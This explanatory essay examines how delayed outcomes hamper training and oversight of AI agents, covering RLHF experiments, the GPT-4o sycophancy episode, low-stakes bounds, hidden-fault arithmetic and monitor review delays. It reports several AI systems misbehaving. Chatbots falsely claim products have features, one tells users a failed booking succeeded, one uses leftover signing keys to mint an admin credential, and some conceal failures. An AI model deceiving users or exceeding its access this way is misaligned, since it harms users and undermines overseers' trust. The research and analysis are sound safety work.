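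Developers could use fewer, larger training rounds, or keep updating the model while they wait for outcomes. If they keep updating it, the model learns from the actions of an older version of the agent, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes language model training as extremely sensitive to such stale data. The agent is also likely to change for other reasons. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task the best models can complete grows by about 75% in 90 days.

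*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes how much delay hurts a learner that chooses an option at every step and finds out some steps later how the choice turned out. It measures performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with always making the best fixed choice. How much delay increases regret depends on whether the learner's environment is stable.

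In a stable world, where each option always has the same odds, delay adds a limited amount to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ·Gᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best option, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of uses of option i that are awaiting outcomes at any one time. In the shortcut example, Δ is 2.3. If the agent does one task a day, at most 90 tasks are awaiting outcomes at once, so the delay adds at most 2.3 × 90 = 207 to the regret. Over many years, this added regret becomes a small part of the total reward.

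If the world can change in any way, even as if an opponent were choosing the outcomes, the delay multiplies the regret instead. For a constant delay of τ steps, the bound is

(τ + 1)·f(n/(τ + 1)),

where f(n) is the bound for n steps without delay. The method behind it runs τ + 1 copies of the learner in rotation, and each copy waits for the outcome of its own last choice before it chooses again. With a delay of 90 steps there are 91 copies, and each gets only 1/91 of the experience. In many problems f grows like √n, and the bound then becomes √91, or about 9.5, times as large.

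Real deployments lie between these cases. The chance that careless code fails under load may stay the same for years, but attackers change their methods, so the stable case is too optimistic for security. The formulas are also upper limits. Joulani and colleagues believed the contrast between adding and multiplying was correct, but had no matching lower limits for learners that see only the results of their own choices.

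In these results, the number of outstanding outcomes matters more than the number of days. An agent that does 100 tasks a day has 9,000 outcomes outstanding after 90 days, so the same delay is a bigger problem with a faster agent.

The theory for a stable world also assumes that the length of the delay does not depend on the outcome. Late harm often violates this assumption, because a breach eventually becomes visible but a key that nobody abuses produces no signal. A firm can avoid this problem by treating each task's outcome as final after a fixed waiting period, such as 90 days. A task counts as safe if no harm has appeared by then, although harm could still appear later.

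Suppose the firm wants to know whether a way of working has a late-failure rate of 5% or 1%. It assigns tasks at random to two options with those true rates and compares the results. The standard formula for the number of matured outcomes per option is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.01, the formula becomes

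n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0099) / 0.0016 ≈ 280.

The firm should expect about 14 failures under one option and 3 under the other. Because these counts are so small, a common correction raises the requirement to about 330 matured outcomes per option. Distinguishing rarer failure rates, such as 0.5% and 0.1%, takes about 2,900 per option.

At 10 tasks a day, split between the options, the firm needs 56 days to start 560 tasks and another 90 days for the last of them to mature, or nearly five months in total. At 100 tasks a day, it needs about 96 days.

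If the firm replaces the model in the meantime, the results describe the old one, but they don't necessarily lose their value. The late-failure rate of an agent that sometimes takes the shortcut is

(share of tasks in which it takes the shortcut) × (failure rate of the shortcut).

Only the failure rate takes 90 days to observe. It may carry over to the new model if the danger lies in the action itself. A permanent key, for example, is equally easy to abuse whichever model created it. If the firm can recognize the shortcut in its logs, it can measure how often the new model takes that shortcut on the first day.

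## Human ratings given before the outcome is known

A person who rates an agent's work can guess how it will turn out, which unit tests cannot do. A reviewer might see a permanent access key in a settings file, anticipate a breach and give a low score months before anyone abuses the key. Human ratings could therefore make the reward reflect delayed consequences. But the guess depends on what the reviewer believes, and the reviewer often learns the facts from the same model that the rating will train.

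Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns human judgements into a reward. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r such that

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

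### The forecast in a rating

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and none of them does. The shopper will discover the truth at home, but rates the chatbot at the end of the chat. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate two ways of valuing such a conversation. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σ b(s)·U(s)
hindsight value = Σ P(s)·U(s).

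Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K", and U(s) is what the shopper gains from the purchase if s is true. The two values differ only in the probabilities they use. One uses b(s), the probability the shopper assigns to s after the conversation, and the other uses P(s), which comes from a separate model of the world that isn't given the conversation.

Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing, for a value of 0. In hindsight, the false answer is worth −1 and the truthful one is still worth 0. Training on the foresight rating therefore rewards the false answer, because the chatbot can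 change what the shopper believes but not whether the television has 8K.

A wary shopper would be harder to fool. If the shopper has 50% confidence in the false answer, it is worth no more to them than the truth, even before the outcome is known. But an evaluator who never learns how the purchases turned out has little reason to become wary.

### Simulated shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings, in which a chatbot advised customers on products, restaurants or online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops. The customer chose one of three options or none. Each option had a price and eight features, each of which could be present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot could see the table of features, so the customer had to ask about them.

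The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and their purchases and supplied the ratings for training. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the results on 1,200 further scenarios.

They measured true utility by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an option without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

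As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. For Llama-2-7B in the shop, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility ended at −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, which was worse for them than buying nothing. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses.

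The −0.71 came from PPO, in which the model keeps producing new responses for the reward model to score. Utility fell less, to −0.51, with DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. The harm was larger with PPO, which lets a model search for new ways to please the rater, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

### What the models told customers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, examined what the group's shop models claimed about the cheapest product in each scenario when given different information about the feature the customer wanted. When the feature was unspecified, Llama-3-8B said the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the table listed the feature as absent, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the probability the model assigned to the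 product having the feature, and concluded that RLHF had changed what the model reported much more than what it could tell was true.

True but misleading statements also became more damaging. Each one lowered the customer's utility by about 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards. The effect was much weaker outside the shop. Across 100 other assistant roles, the four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked became only about 8 to 10 percentage points more common.

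A formula helps to explain how training can turn a modest habit into a dominant one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of the last step of RLHF. Suppose a share p of the original model's responses has some feature, such as an unjustified promise, and these responses score Δ points higher than the rest. If all responses within each group score the same, the share after training, p′, satisfies

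p′/(1 − p′) = e^(βΔ) · p/(1 − p),

where β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Starting from 20%, the share rises to 40% when βΔ is 1 and to 83% when βΔ is 3. The two increases in the shop would correspond to values of about 3.0 and 2.8.

If Δ is negative, the same training makes the feature rarer, so RLHF does not always push toward falsehood. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which the user held a false belief. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, agreeing with the user scored higher on average than correcting them. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate responses increased agreement with the false belief on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

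The problem also affects models that use tools. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One task was to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told them the booking had succeeded, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea because of the weather.

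In a separate simulation of therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and to answer the others appropriately. Such a change would barely affect an average over all users.

### The human study

The simulated customers might not behave like people, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 participants online for *RLHS*. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and ten others used a version trained on hindsight feedback. Participants asked about a required feature or the price, received answers that the model had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot. Next, the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and the buyers chose to keep or return the product.

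| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

With 100 people per model, the 0.05-point gap between the two models' immediate ratings is well within chance, but the 1.06-point gap after the outcome is not. A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better model.

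Higher immediate ratings predicted higher true utility from purchases among people who used the model trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation among users of the other model. Both groups answered the same question at the same point. A developer therefore cannot validate an early rating once and then rely on it, because training on the rating can destroy the correlation that made it useful.

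The study was limited by its short sessions, which took about five minutes including the reveal of the outcome, and by its use of only ten scenarios. In a separate check, Llama-3.1-70B's preferences matched the human majority in all ten scenarios tested, but this would not be very surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 75%.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave human evaluators limited time to judge answers and compared their verdicts with the known correct ones. RLHF made the evaluators more likely to accept the models' wrong answers. They missed mistakes that they could have found in the answers, so a mistake with no visible effect yet should be at least as easy to miss.

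### Rating after a simulated outcome

The remedy in *RLHS* is to let evaluators see an outcome before they rate. Waiting for the real one would take too long and could expose people to real harm, so a language model simulates it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a customer, who may be simulated.
2. The customer decides what to buy.
3. A second model, called the world model, generates what happens next, such as the customer finding that the television lacks 8K.
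4. The evaluator rates the conversation in the light of that outcome, and the developer trains the chatbot on the rating.

For Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, this raised utility from −0.71 to 0.18 but lowered satisfaction from 0.97 to 0.41. The benefits carried over to some other tests. On questions about hallucination (confident false output), Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

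Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be accurate to help. The world model does not see the conversation, so its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot said, and the chatbot gains nothing by painting a rosier picture. In the television example, suppose the world model is wrong about the resolution with probability e. A false answer that leads to a purchase then earns, on average,

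(1 − e)·(−1) + e·1 = 2e − 1.

The truthful answer earns 0, so the false one earns less whenever the error rate e is below one half. At an error rate of 20%, it earns −0.6. The experiments partly support this. Utility reached 0.18 with the 70B model as the simulator and 0.12 with the small chatbot's own model.

This is a good argument about random errors, but it doesn't cover errors that always go in the same direction. If the simulation always stops before the harm appears, e is 1 for that harm and the bad choice earns the full reward. For example, a world model asked what happens after a data export is repaired might well describe records arriving on time every night. An evaluator reading this would approve of the permanent key, even though nobody had deceived them.

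The chatbot can also exploit the world model's errors without influencing them, because errors that don't depend on the conversation can still depend on the action it leads to. If the world model overrates one brand of television, training will favour recommending that brand, which the chatbot can do without saying anything false.

One failure reported in *RLHS* involved a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 dishwasher and a $770 one both had them, but the chatbot trained on hindsight named only the more expensive one as suitable, and the customer bought it. The evaluator's simulated outcome covered only the chosen product, which did have adjustable racks, so the purchase looked like a success. Its true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. The researchers also tried showing evaluators the facts about all three options, which would have exposed the omission.

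### How far ahead a simulation must look

Liang and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks as the simulation covers more time. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, stopping after N steps can distort the difference in value between two ways of behaving by at most

γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The bound shrinks slowly when γ is close to 1. With steps of one day and γ = 0.999, the total value at stake is at most 1,000. A simulation of 30 days leaves a possible error of about 970, and one of 245 days, long enough to reach the abuse of the access key, still leaves about 780. These are worst cases, and most actions will not have nearly all of their effects late. But the theorem gives no protection against the ones that do.

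The experiments hardly tested this, because their outcomes were simple and fixed in advance. The product table showed whether a television had 8K before the conversation started, and the error message for the failed ticket booking already existed. In both cases, someone else could have given the rater the missing information immediately. In the access key example, nobody could have looked up the breach in March. The experiments are therefore good evidence that premature ratings can mislead training, but weak evidence that simulation can replace an outcome that is months away.

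Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tested simulations that look further ahead. A language model takes a piece of advice, generates a branching chain of social events that might follow over days, months or years, and describes how each would affect different groups of people. The model that gave the advice then revises its answer. On 100 prompts with harms that were not obvious, this improved detection of the harms by over 20%. But another language model judged the revised answers in the main comparisons, and the researchers compared the forecasts with later events in only one retrospective case.

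That case was Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. The researchers removed the names and dates from the story, and the simulation still predicted an investigation and public anger. But the model's training data probably included the scandal, so this is closer to recall than to prediction. Of the errors the researchers classified in their simulated chains, 71.6% were causal, meaning that an event did not plausibly follow from the one before. They also note that the method does not model how uncertain each step is. This is a serious gap for rare harms, where the evaluator needs to know whether the chance of a breach is 5% or 0.1%.

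Liang, who was first author on *RLHS*, has since moved toward real outcomes that arrive quickly. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that act, let the user see the result and store any correction in memory. If a user switches from Coke to tea, the agent fetches the wrong drink once and the user corrects it. The paper proves that an agent corrected after its first error makes about one mistake per change in preference, while one that never receives such feedback keeps making them. The proof requires the correction to arrive before the next task, so it doesn't apply when outcomes come late.

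### The GPT-4o update

The models in these experiments were small, but OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, a model then available to the public in ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Fortune reported that the model enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

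By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

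OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the episode is a plausible but unmeasured case of harm from short-term feedback. It also doesn't closely match the case of the false product claims, because users may have enjoyed the flattery without forming any forecast.

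Like the training signal, OpenAI's checks before the launch relied on immediate reactions, which could confirm that people liked the model but were unlikely to reveal what they would think later. The company gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between responses and their patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because the users had reacted well.

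The company noticed this problem within days because the flattery was visible in the responses. Bad advice about a job or a medicine could seem sound when read and cause harm much later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations on Claude.ai, found above-average thumbs-up rates when the assistant's influence might undermine the user's own judgement or control. The researchers acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the assistant.

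After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In August the company reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was working to better measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Measuring satisfaction later removes the need to forecast it, but delays the feedback. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so ratings collected after three months would often have applied to a version it had already replaced.

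## How much harm can build up before the first correction

While a developer waits three months for ratings, the agent keeps working and repeats any bad behaviour across tasks. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on how much damage the agent can do in the meantime. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described "low-stakes" situations, where waiting is acceptable because no small number of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

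Christiano wanted to study how to give an AI system a good objective without also having to guarantee that it never makes a disastrous mistake in a new situation. If each mistake does little harm, the developer can let the system make mistakes and keep training it on the results.

### The low-stakes bound

The aim is for the system's total loss, compared with an equally capable model that does what its operators want, to stay within

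O(ρk√T).

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (rho) limits the harm of one decision. It is the largest difference in expected value between two possible outputs at one step, assuming that the system behaves well at every later step.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can change the system. If k is 100, the model that makes decision 1,000 has learned from the first 900.
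- O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of".

The square root arises because the system does less harm as it learns. If the average harm per decision shrinks like 1/√t, the total over T decisions grows like √T, so four times as many decisions cause only twice the harm. Christiano's argument relies on a theorem about convex problems, a simple class in which small improvements always lead to the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and he gives only a heuristic argument for that case.

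Before it is retrained, the system can make k decisions, each doing up to ρ of harm, so it can do at most ρk of harm in total. Suppose an agent changes 500 settings a day in a firm's software, the worst single change costs $10, and the firm can retrain the agent on new data within seven days. Then k is 3,500 and ρk is $35,000. A firm that earns a million dollars a year from the agent could probably tolerate that loss.

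For this firm, ρk is more useful than the full formula. The harm from T decisions can never exceed ρT, so if the constant is one, the bound adds no information until √T exceeds k, which would take about 12 million decisions, or 67 years. A worst-case result on delayed learning by Joulani and colleagues suggests that √k could replace k, in which case the bound would become useful after the first week.

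A system can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world where any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong there if people did not understand the pieces.

He also admits that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, partly because the best choice may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. So he asks only that the system do as well in expectation as an aligned model would, given what anyone could know at the time.

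### When outcomes arrive late

Christiano's k covers the time needed to retrain on data that the developer already has. It does not separately count the wait for data that show how a decision turned out. The extension below adds that wait and is not part of Christiano's proposal. If the agent makes N decisions a day, and C, D and R are the consequence delay, detection delay and correction time in days, then

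harm before the first correction ≤ ρ·N·(C + D + R).

Suppose bad changes take 150 days to have a visible effect, the firm needs another 30 days to notice and trace it, and retraining still takes seven. The limit rises from $35,000 to $935,000. Each change can still cost at most $10, but the delay alone means the firm could lose almost a year's earnings from the agent before it corrects anything, so the firm is no longer in the low-stakes setting.

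The limit is far above the likely loss if mistakes are rare and unrelated. If 0.2% of the changes are faulty and each faulty one costs $10, the expected loss over those 187 days is only $1,870. The limit matters more when one mistake affects most of the decisions, as when an agent adopts a bad default and applies it everywhere. The same model makes all 500 changes a day, so its mistakes are more likely to share a cause than those of 50 engineers.

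The extension also assumes that the firm learns only from outcomes. If a reviewer or monitoring program can detect a bad change on the day the agent makes it, the firm can train on that judgement immediately, and C and D drop out of the formula. So the extra delay applies only to harms that nobody can detect in advance or that nobody looks for.

### The number of hidden faults

Little's law, a theorem about queues, gives a more typical figure than the worst case. In a steady state,

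L = λW,

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive per unit of time, and W is the average time each one stays. MathWorld gives the example of a college that admits 6,000 students a year for an average of two years each, and so has about 12,000 students enrolled.

Here the items are faults that the agent has created and nobody has found. If the agent makes 500 changes a day and 0.2% of them are faulty, it creates one new fault a day. If the average fault takes 180 days to discover, the firm has 1 × 180 = 180 hidden faults at any time. Real faults vary widely in how long they stay hidden, but the law depends only on the average.

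| Case | Changes per day | Days to discovery | Hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 180 | 180 |
| Half the delay | 500 | 90 | 90 |
| Ten times the speed | 5,000 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Both | 5,000 | 90 | 900 |
| Ten times the speed, a tenth of the delay | 5,000 | 18 | 180 |

A firm that speeds up its agent tenfold will therefore be worse off unless it finds faults within 18 days or cuts the share of faulty changes from 0.2% to 0.02%.

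The firm cannot use the number of faults found each week to estimate how many remain hidden. In a steady state, it finds faults as fast as the agent creates them, which is one a day whether the average delay is ten days or a thousand. To estimate the hidden number, the firm has to record how old each fault was when it was found.

The early months of a deployment are even more misleading. If every fault takes exactly 180 days to discover, the firm finds none for the first 180 days, while the number of hidden faults rises steadily to 180. A manager who sees this clean record might well give the agent more work.

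Stopping the agent on the day the first fault is discovered would prevent new ones, but the other 179 would keep surfacing, one a day, for about six months. The firm could find them sooner by searching the agent's logs for changes like the one it has just found. Other agents can also use what past work leaves behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a test run in which one of OpenAI's models found signing-key material left by earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

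Little's law assumes that every fault eventually leaves the system. If one fault in ten is never found, the number of hidden faults keeps growing by about 36 a year. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* points out that the relation is numerically exact over a finite interval, so no steady state is necessary for a period that starts and ends with no hidden faults. A firm could use the law to check its own figures for a finished project, once it has found all the faults.

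A single fault can also build up exposure if it affects everything that passes through a system. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. The roughly 50,000 people with access generated about 133 million exchanges, or around 400,000 a day. The fault was in a company's configuration, not an agent's action, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure harm. But anyone who checked the setting could have found the problem on the first day, so nearly all of the delay was detection delay.

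### Strong correction on old information

Once the first bad reports arrive, a firm may respond drastically to make up for the delay. If the reports describe how things were months ago, that response can overcorrect the agent's behavior.

A shower with a long pipe is an everyday example. *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* (Peet, 2018) describes a bather who turns the hot tap in proportion to how far the water is from the right temperature. The water takes time to travel from the tap to the shower head, so the bather feels the result of an earlier adjustment. An impatient bather keeps turning the tap while the water feels cold and is scalded when the hot water arrives.

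In symbols,

dx/dt = −g·x(t − τ).

Here x is the distance from the right level, τ (tau) is the age of the information, and g is the strength of the correction, meaning the share of the observed gap that the controller corrects per unit of time. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the possible results for g = 1. Rescaling time extends them to any g:

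- If gτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, x returns smoothly to zero from a constant starting level.
- If gτ is between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, x overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings die out.
- If gτ is greater than π/2, the swings grow.

At the limit of π/2, the system swings forever at the same size. If x(t) is the steady wave cos(ωt), its rate of change is −ω·sin(ωt). For the equation to hold, g·cos(ωt − ωτ) must equal ω·sin(ωt), which happens when ωτ = π/2 and g = ω, so gτ = π/2. Each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so a full swing lasts 2π/ω, or four times the delay.

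With information 30 days old, correcting up to about 1.2% of the observed gap per day closes the gap without overshooting, while correcting more than 5.2% per day causes growing swings. With information 180 days old, both limits are one-sixth as high. Even at the strongest correction that avoids overshoot, the remaining gap eventually shrinks by only about 63% over each period equal to the delay. A firm that sees outcomes after six months would need most of a year or more to remove most of the problem this way.

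Suppose an agent has ten more permissions than it should. Each month its managers read a report describing the situation two months earlier, and remove as many permissions as it shows in excess. After one month the excess is gone. But the next two reports still show ten too many, so by the third month the agent lacks 20 permissions that it needs. Staff complain, and once the reports show the shortage, the managers start giving permissions back. By the eighth month the agent has 40 too many, four times the original excess. If the managers had corrected only a quarter of the reported excess or shortage each month, the agent would never have been short of more than one or two permissions.

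Real managers would probably notice what they were doing, because they know which permissions they have already removed. Using that knowledge is the best remedy, and it fits Peet's explanation of the shower, in which the state of the system includes the water still in the pipe as well as the temperature at the shower head. A firm can account for its equivalent of that water by judging each report against the permissions that were in force when the agent acted. It can then make one strong correction and wait.

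The equation describes repeated adjustments made in proportion to old reports. It isn't a reason to avoid switching off an agent that is doing serious damage, since an agent with too few permissions usually does much less harm than one with too many. The limit of π/2 is for a single fixed delay. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) shows that a loop that is stable with one fixed delay is also stable when the delays are spread around the same average. A firm whose reports mix recent and old outcomes may therefore be able to make larger adjustments, or tolerate a longer average delay, than the formula suggests.

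Delayed correction contributed to the crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 shortly after take-off on 9 January 2021. The accident report attributed the crash to a build-up of faults, combined with overcompensation and a delayed reaction by the control systems, according to *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes a trade-off in small drones, whose filters remove noise from the sensor readings but add delay, which can make the drone unstable. A firm faces a similar trade-off when it averages several months of incident reports, because the average is less noisy but relies on older data.

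Van Beers and colleagues found a warning sign in 247 drone flights, some with intact propellers and the rest with deliberately damaged ones. As damage increased to 15%, each rotor-speed reading depended more on the one before, which suggests that the drone was recovering more slowly from small disturbances. At 10% damage, the drone still flew almost normally because its controller compensated. A firm could look for the same slow recovery in its incident counts. But a drone produces many readings a second, while a firm with a delay of months would wait years for enough data.

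There is little evidence yet of AI companies overcorrecting in this way. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new classifier to monitor them. Most of the training had since resumed, but some environments remained paused pending manual review. Nothing in the account suggests that the pause was excessive.

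### Measuring the time to review and patch

Companies publish few figures on how quickly they correct their agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that they report a "time-to-review-and-patch" to the US government. The proposal comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and concerns agents that AI companies use in their own research. The measure adds up three intervals:

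1. from the agent's activity to a flag by an automated monitor
2. from the flag to a review by a person
3. from the review to a fix.

In one incident at OpenAI, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The total delay was at most about 2 hours 48 minutes, and roughly 89% of it came after the person had started reviewing.

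Anthropic, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, says reviews almost always happen within a week, or within a few days early in a deployment. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. The researchers argue that an incident that produced 5,000 flags could therefore create a backlog of years, since reviewing them at 50 a week would take 100 weeks.

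That calculation assumes a person has to read all 5,000. Anthropic's filters normally pass on only about one flag in 2,000, which would leave two or three. The researchers acknowledge that staff could also work faster in an emergency. But the filters might pass on far more than usual in a serious incident, and the queue would keep growing for as long as more than 50 cases a week needed human review.

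The measure covers only issues that the monitors flag correctly. To estimate what the monitors miss, Pistillo and colleagues propose a separate test in which a company plants flaws in its agents' work and counts how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have begun to let outsiders test their monitors in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the flags.

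### What faster patching leaves alone

Fixing an agent within minutes of learning about a fault works well in incidents like OpenAI's, where the monitor detected the behaviour almost immediately. If the company had stopped the run as soon as the review began, the whole interval would have been about 18 minutes.

Faster patching shortens only the correction time. In the permanent access key case, revoking the key as soon as an engineer traced the abuse would have cut the total from 268 days to 266.

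Faster patching can't limit the harm from an incident until someone notices it. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar discusses the company's account of its cybersecurity test incidents, the earliest of which occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The evidence was in the transcripts, so the company could have found the incident sooner by reading them earlier. In OpenAI's case, Axios reported that there were warning signs weeks before the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

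A better version of the objection is that companies can use AI to find faults as well as to fix them. If an agent works ten times as fast and other agents inspect its work ten times as fast, the number of hidden faults need not grow. This could greatly shorten the detection delay and even prevent some late harms. For example, a monitor set to treat permanent keys as dangerous can flag one on the day an agent creates it, months before anyone abuses it. But such monitoring helps only with faults that the monitor can detect from the action alone.

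For the remaining faults, the consequence delay sets a minimum on the average number hidden at any time. Suppose the firm with 500 changes a day detects every effect as soon as it appears, but effects take 150 days to appear. It will have 150 hidden faults on average, however fast it patches. To have no more than 20, it has to reduce the share of faulty changes from 0.2% to about 0.03%, or limit the agent to about 67 changes a day.

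## What human reviewers can know before and after the effects appear

A firm can reduce hidden faults if people catch bad actions before the agent carries them out. At that point a reviewer can still refuse the action, but has to forecast its effects. A reviewer who sees it months later may know the effects, but can no longer stop the action and has to reconstruct its cause from whatever records remain. In the access key example, an engineer on 2 March would have had to guess whether an outsider would ever find the key. By 23 November the engineer knew that an outsider had, but needed old logs to learn why the agent chose a permanent key.

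A firm can review at both times. This improves its approvals only if reviewers learn from what happened to the actions they approved earlier.

### Checking the result of a task

People often review an agent's output shortly after it finishes. Passi and Singh (2026) studied this kind of review in *The Oversight Fallacy*, for the research institute Data & Society. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary lab tasks by methods scientists would accept.

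In one task, an agent produced a result that the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the allowed margin, so they would have passed a check of its output. But when the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

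Suppose a program is meant to report the average speed of five flies but reports only the third fly's speed. If the flies move at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres a second, the program gives the correct answer, 10. If the next five move at 6, 8, 15, 9 and 12, the average is still 10, but the program gives 15. A reviewer who checked only the first result would have approved a program that fails on later data.

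The lead researcher also described an error that is harder to see. An agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one frame. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible. The researcher's quick check was whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should when a fly walks. This check exposes some mistakes but misses a one-frame shift, because the legs still alternate.

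*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives other reasons why a review of outputs misses errors. An agent can delete a file on the way to a correct answer, misreport what a tool returned, or write a summary that conceals a failure. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its unit tests. The position paper draws on other people's studies and describes some of that evidence as early.

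Reading the whole record would catch more, but it takes a long time. In an example from Passi and Singh, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which produced a log of 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read it. A firm whose agents did 500 such tasks a day would need about 31 people reading full time.

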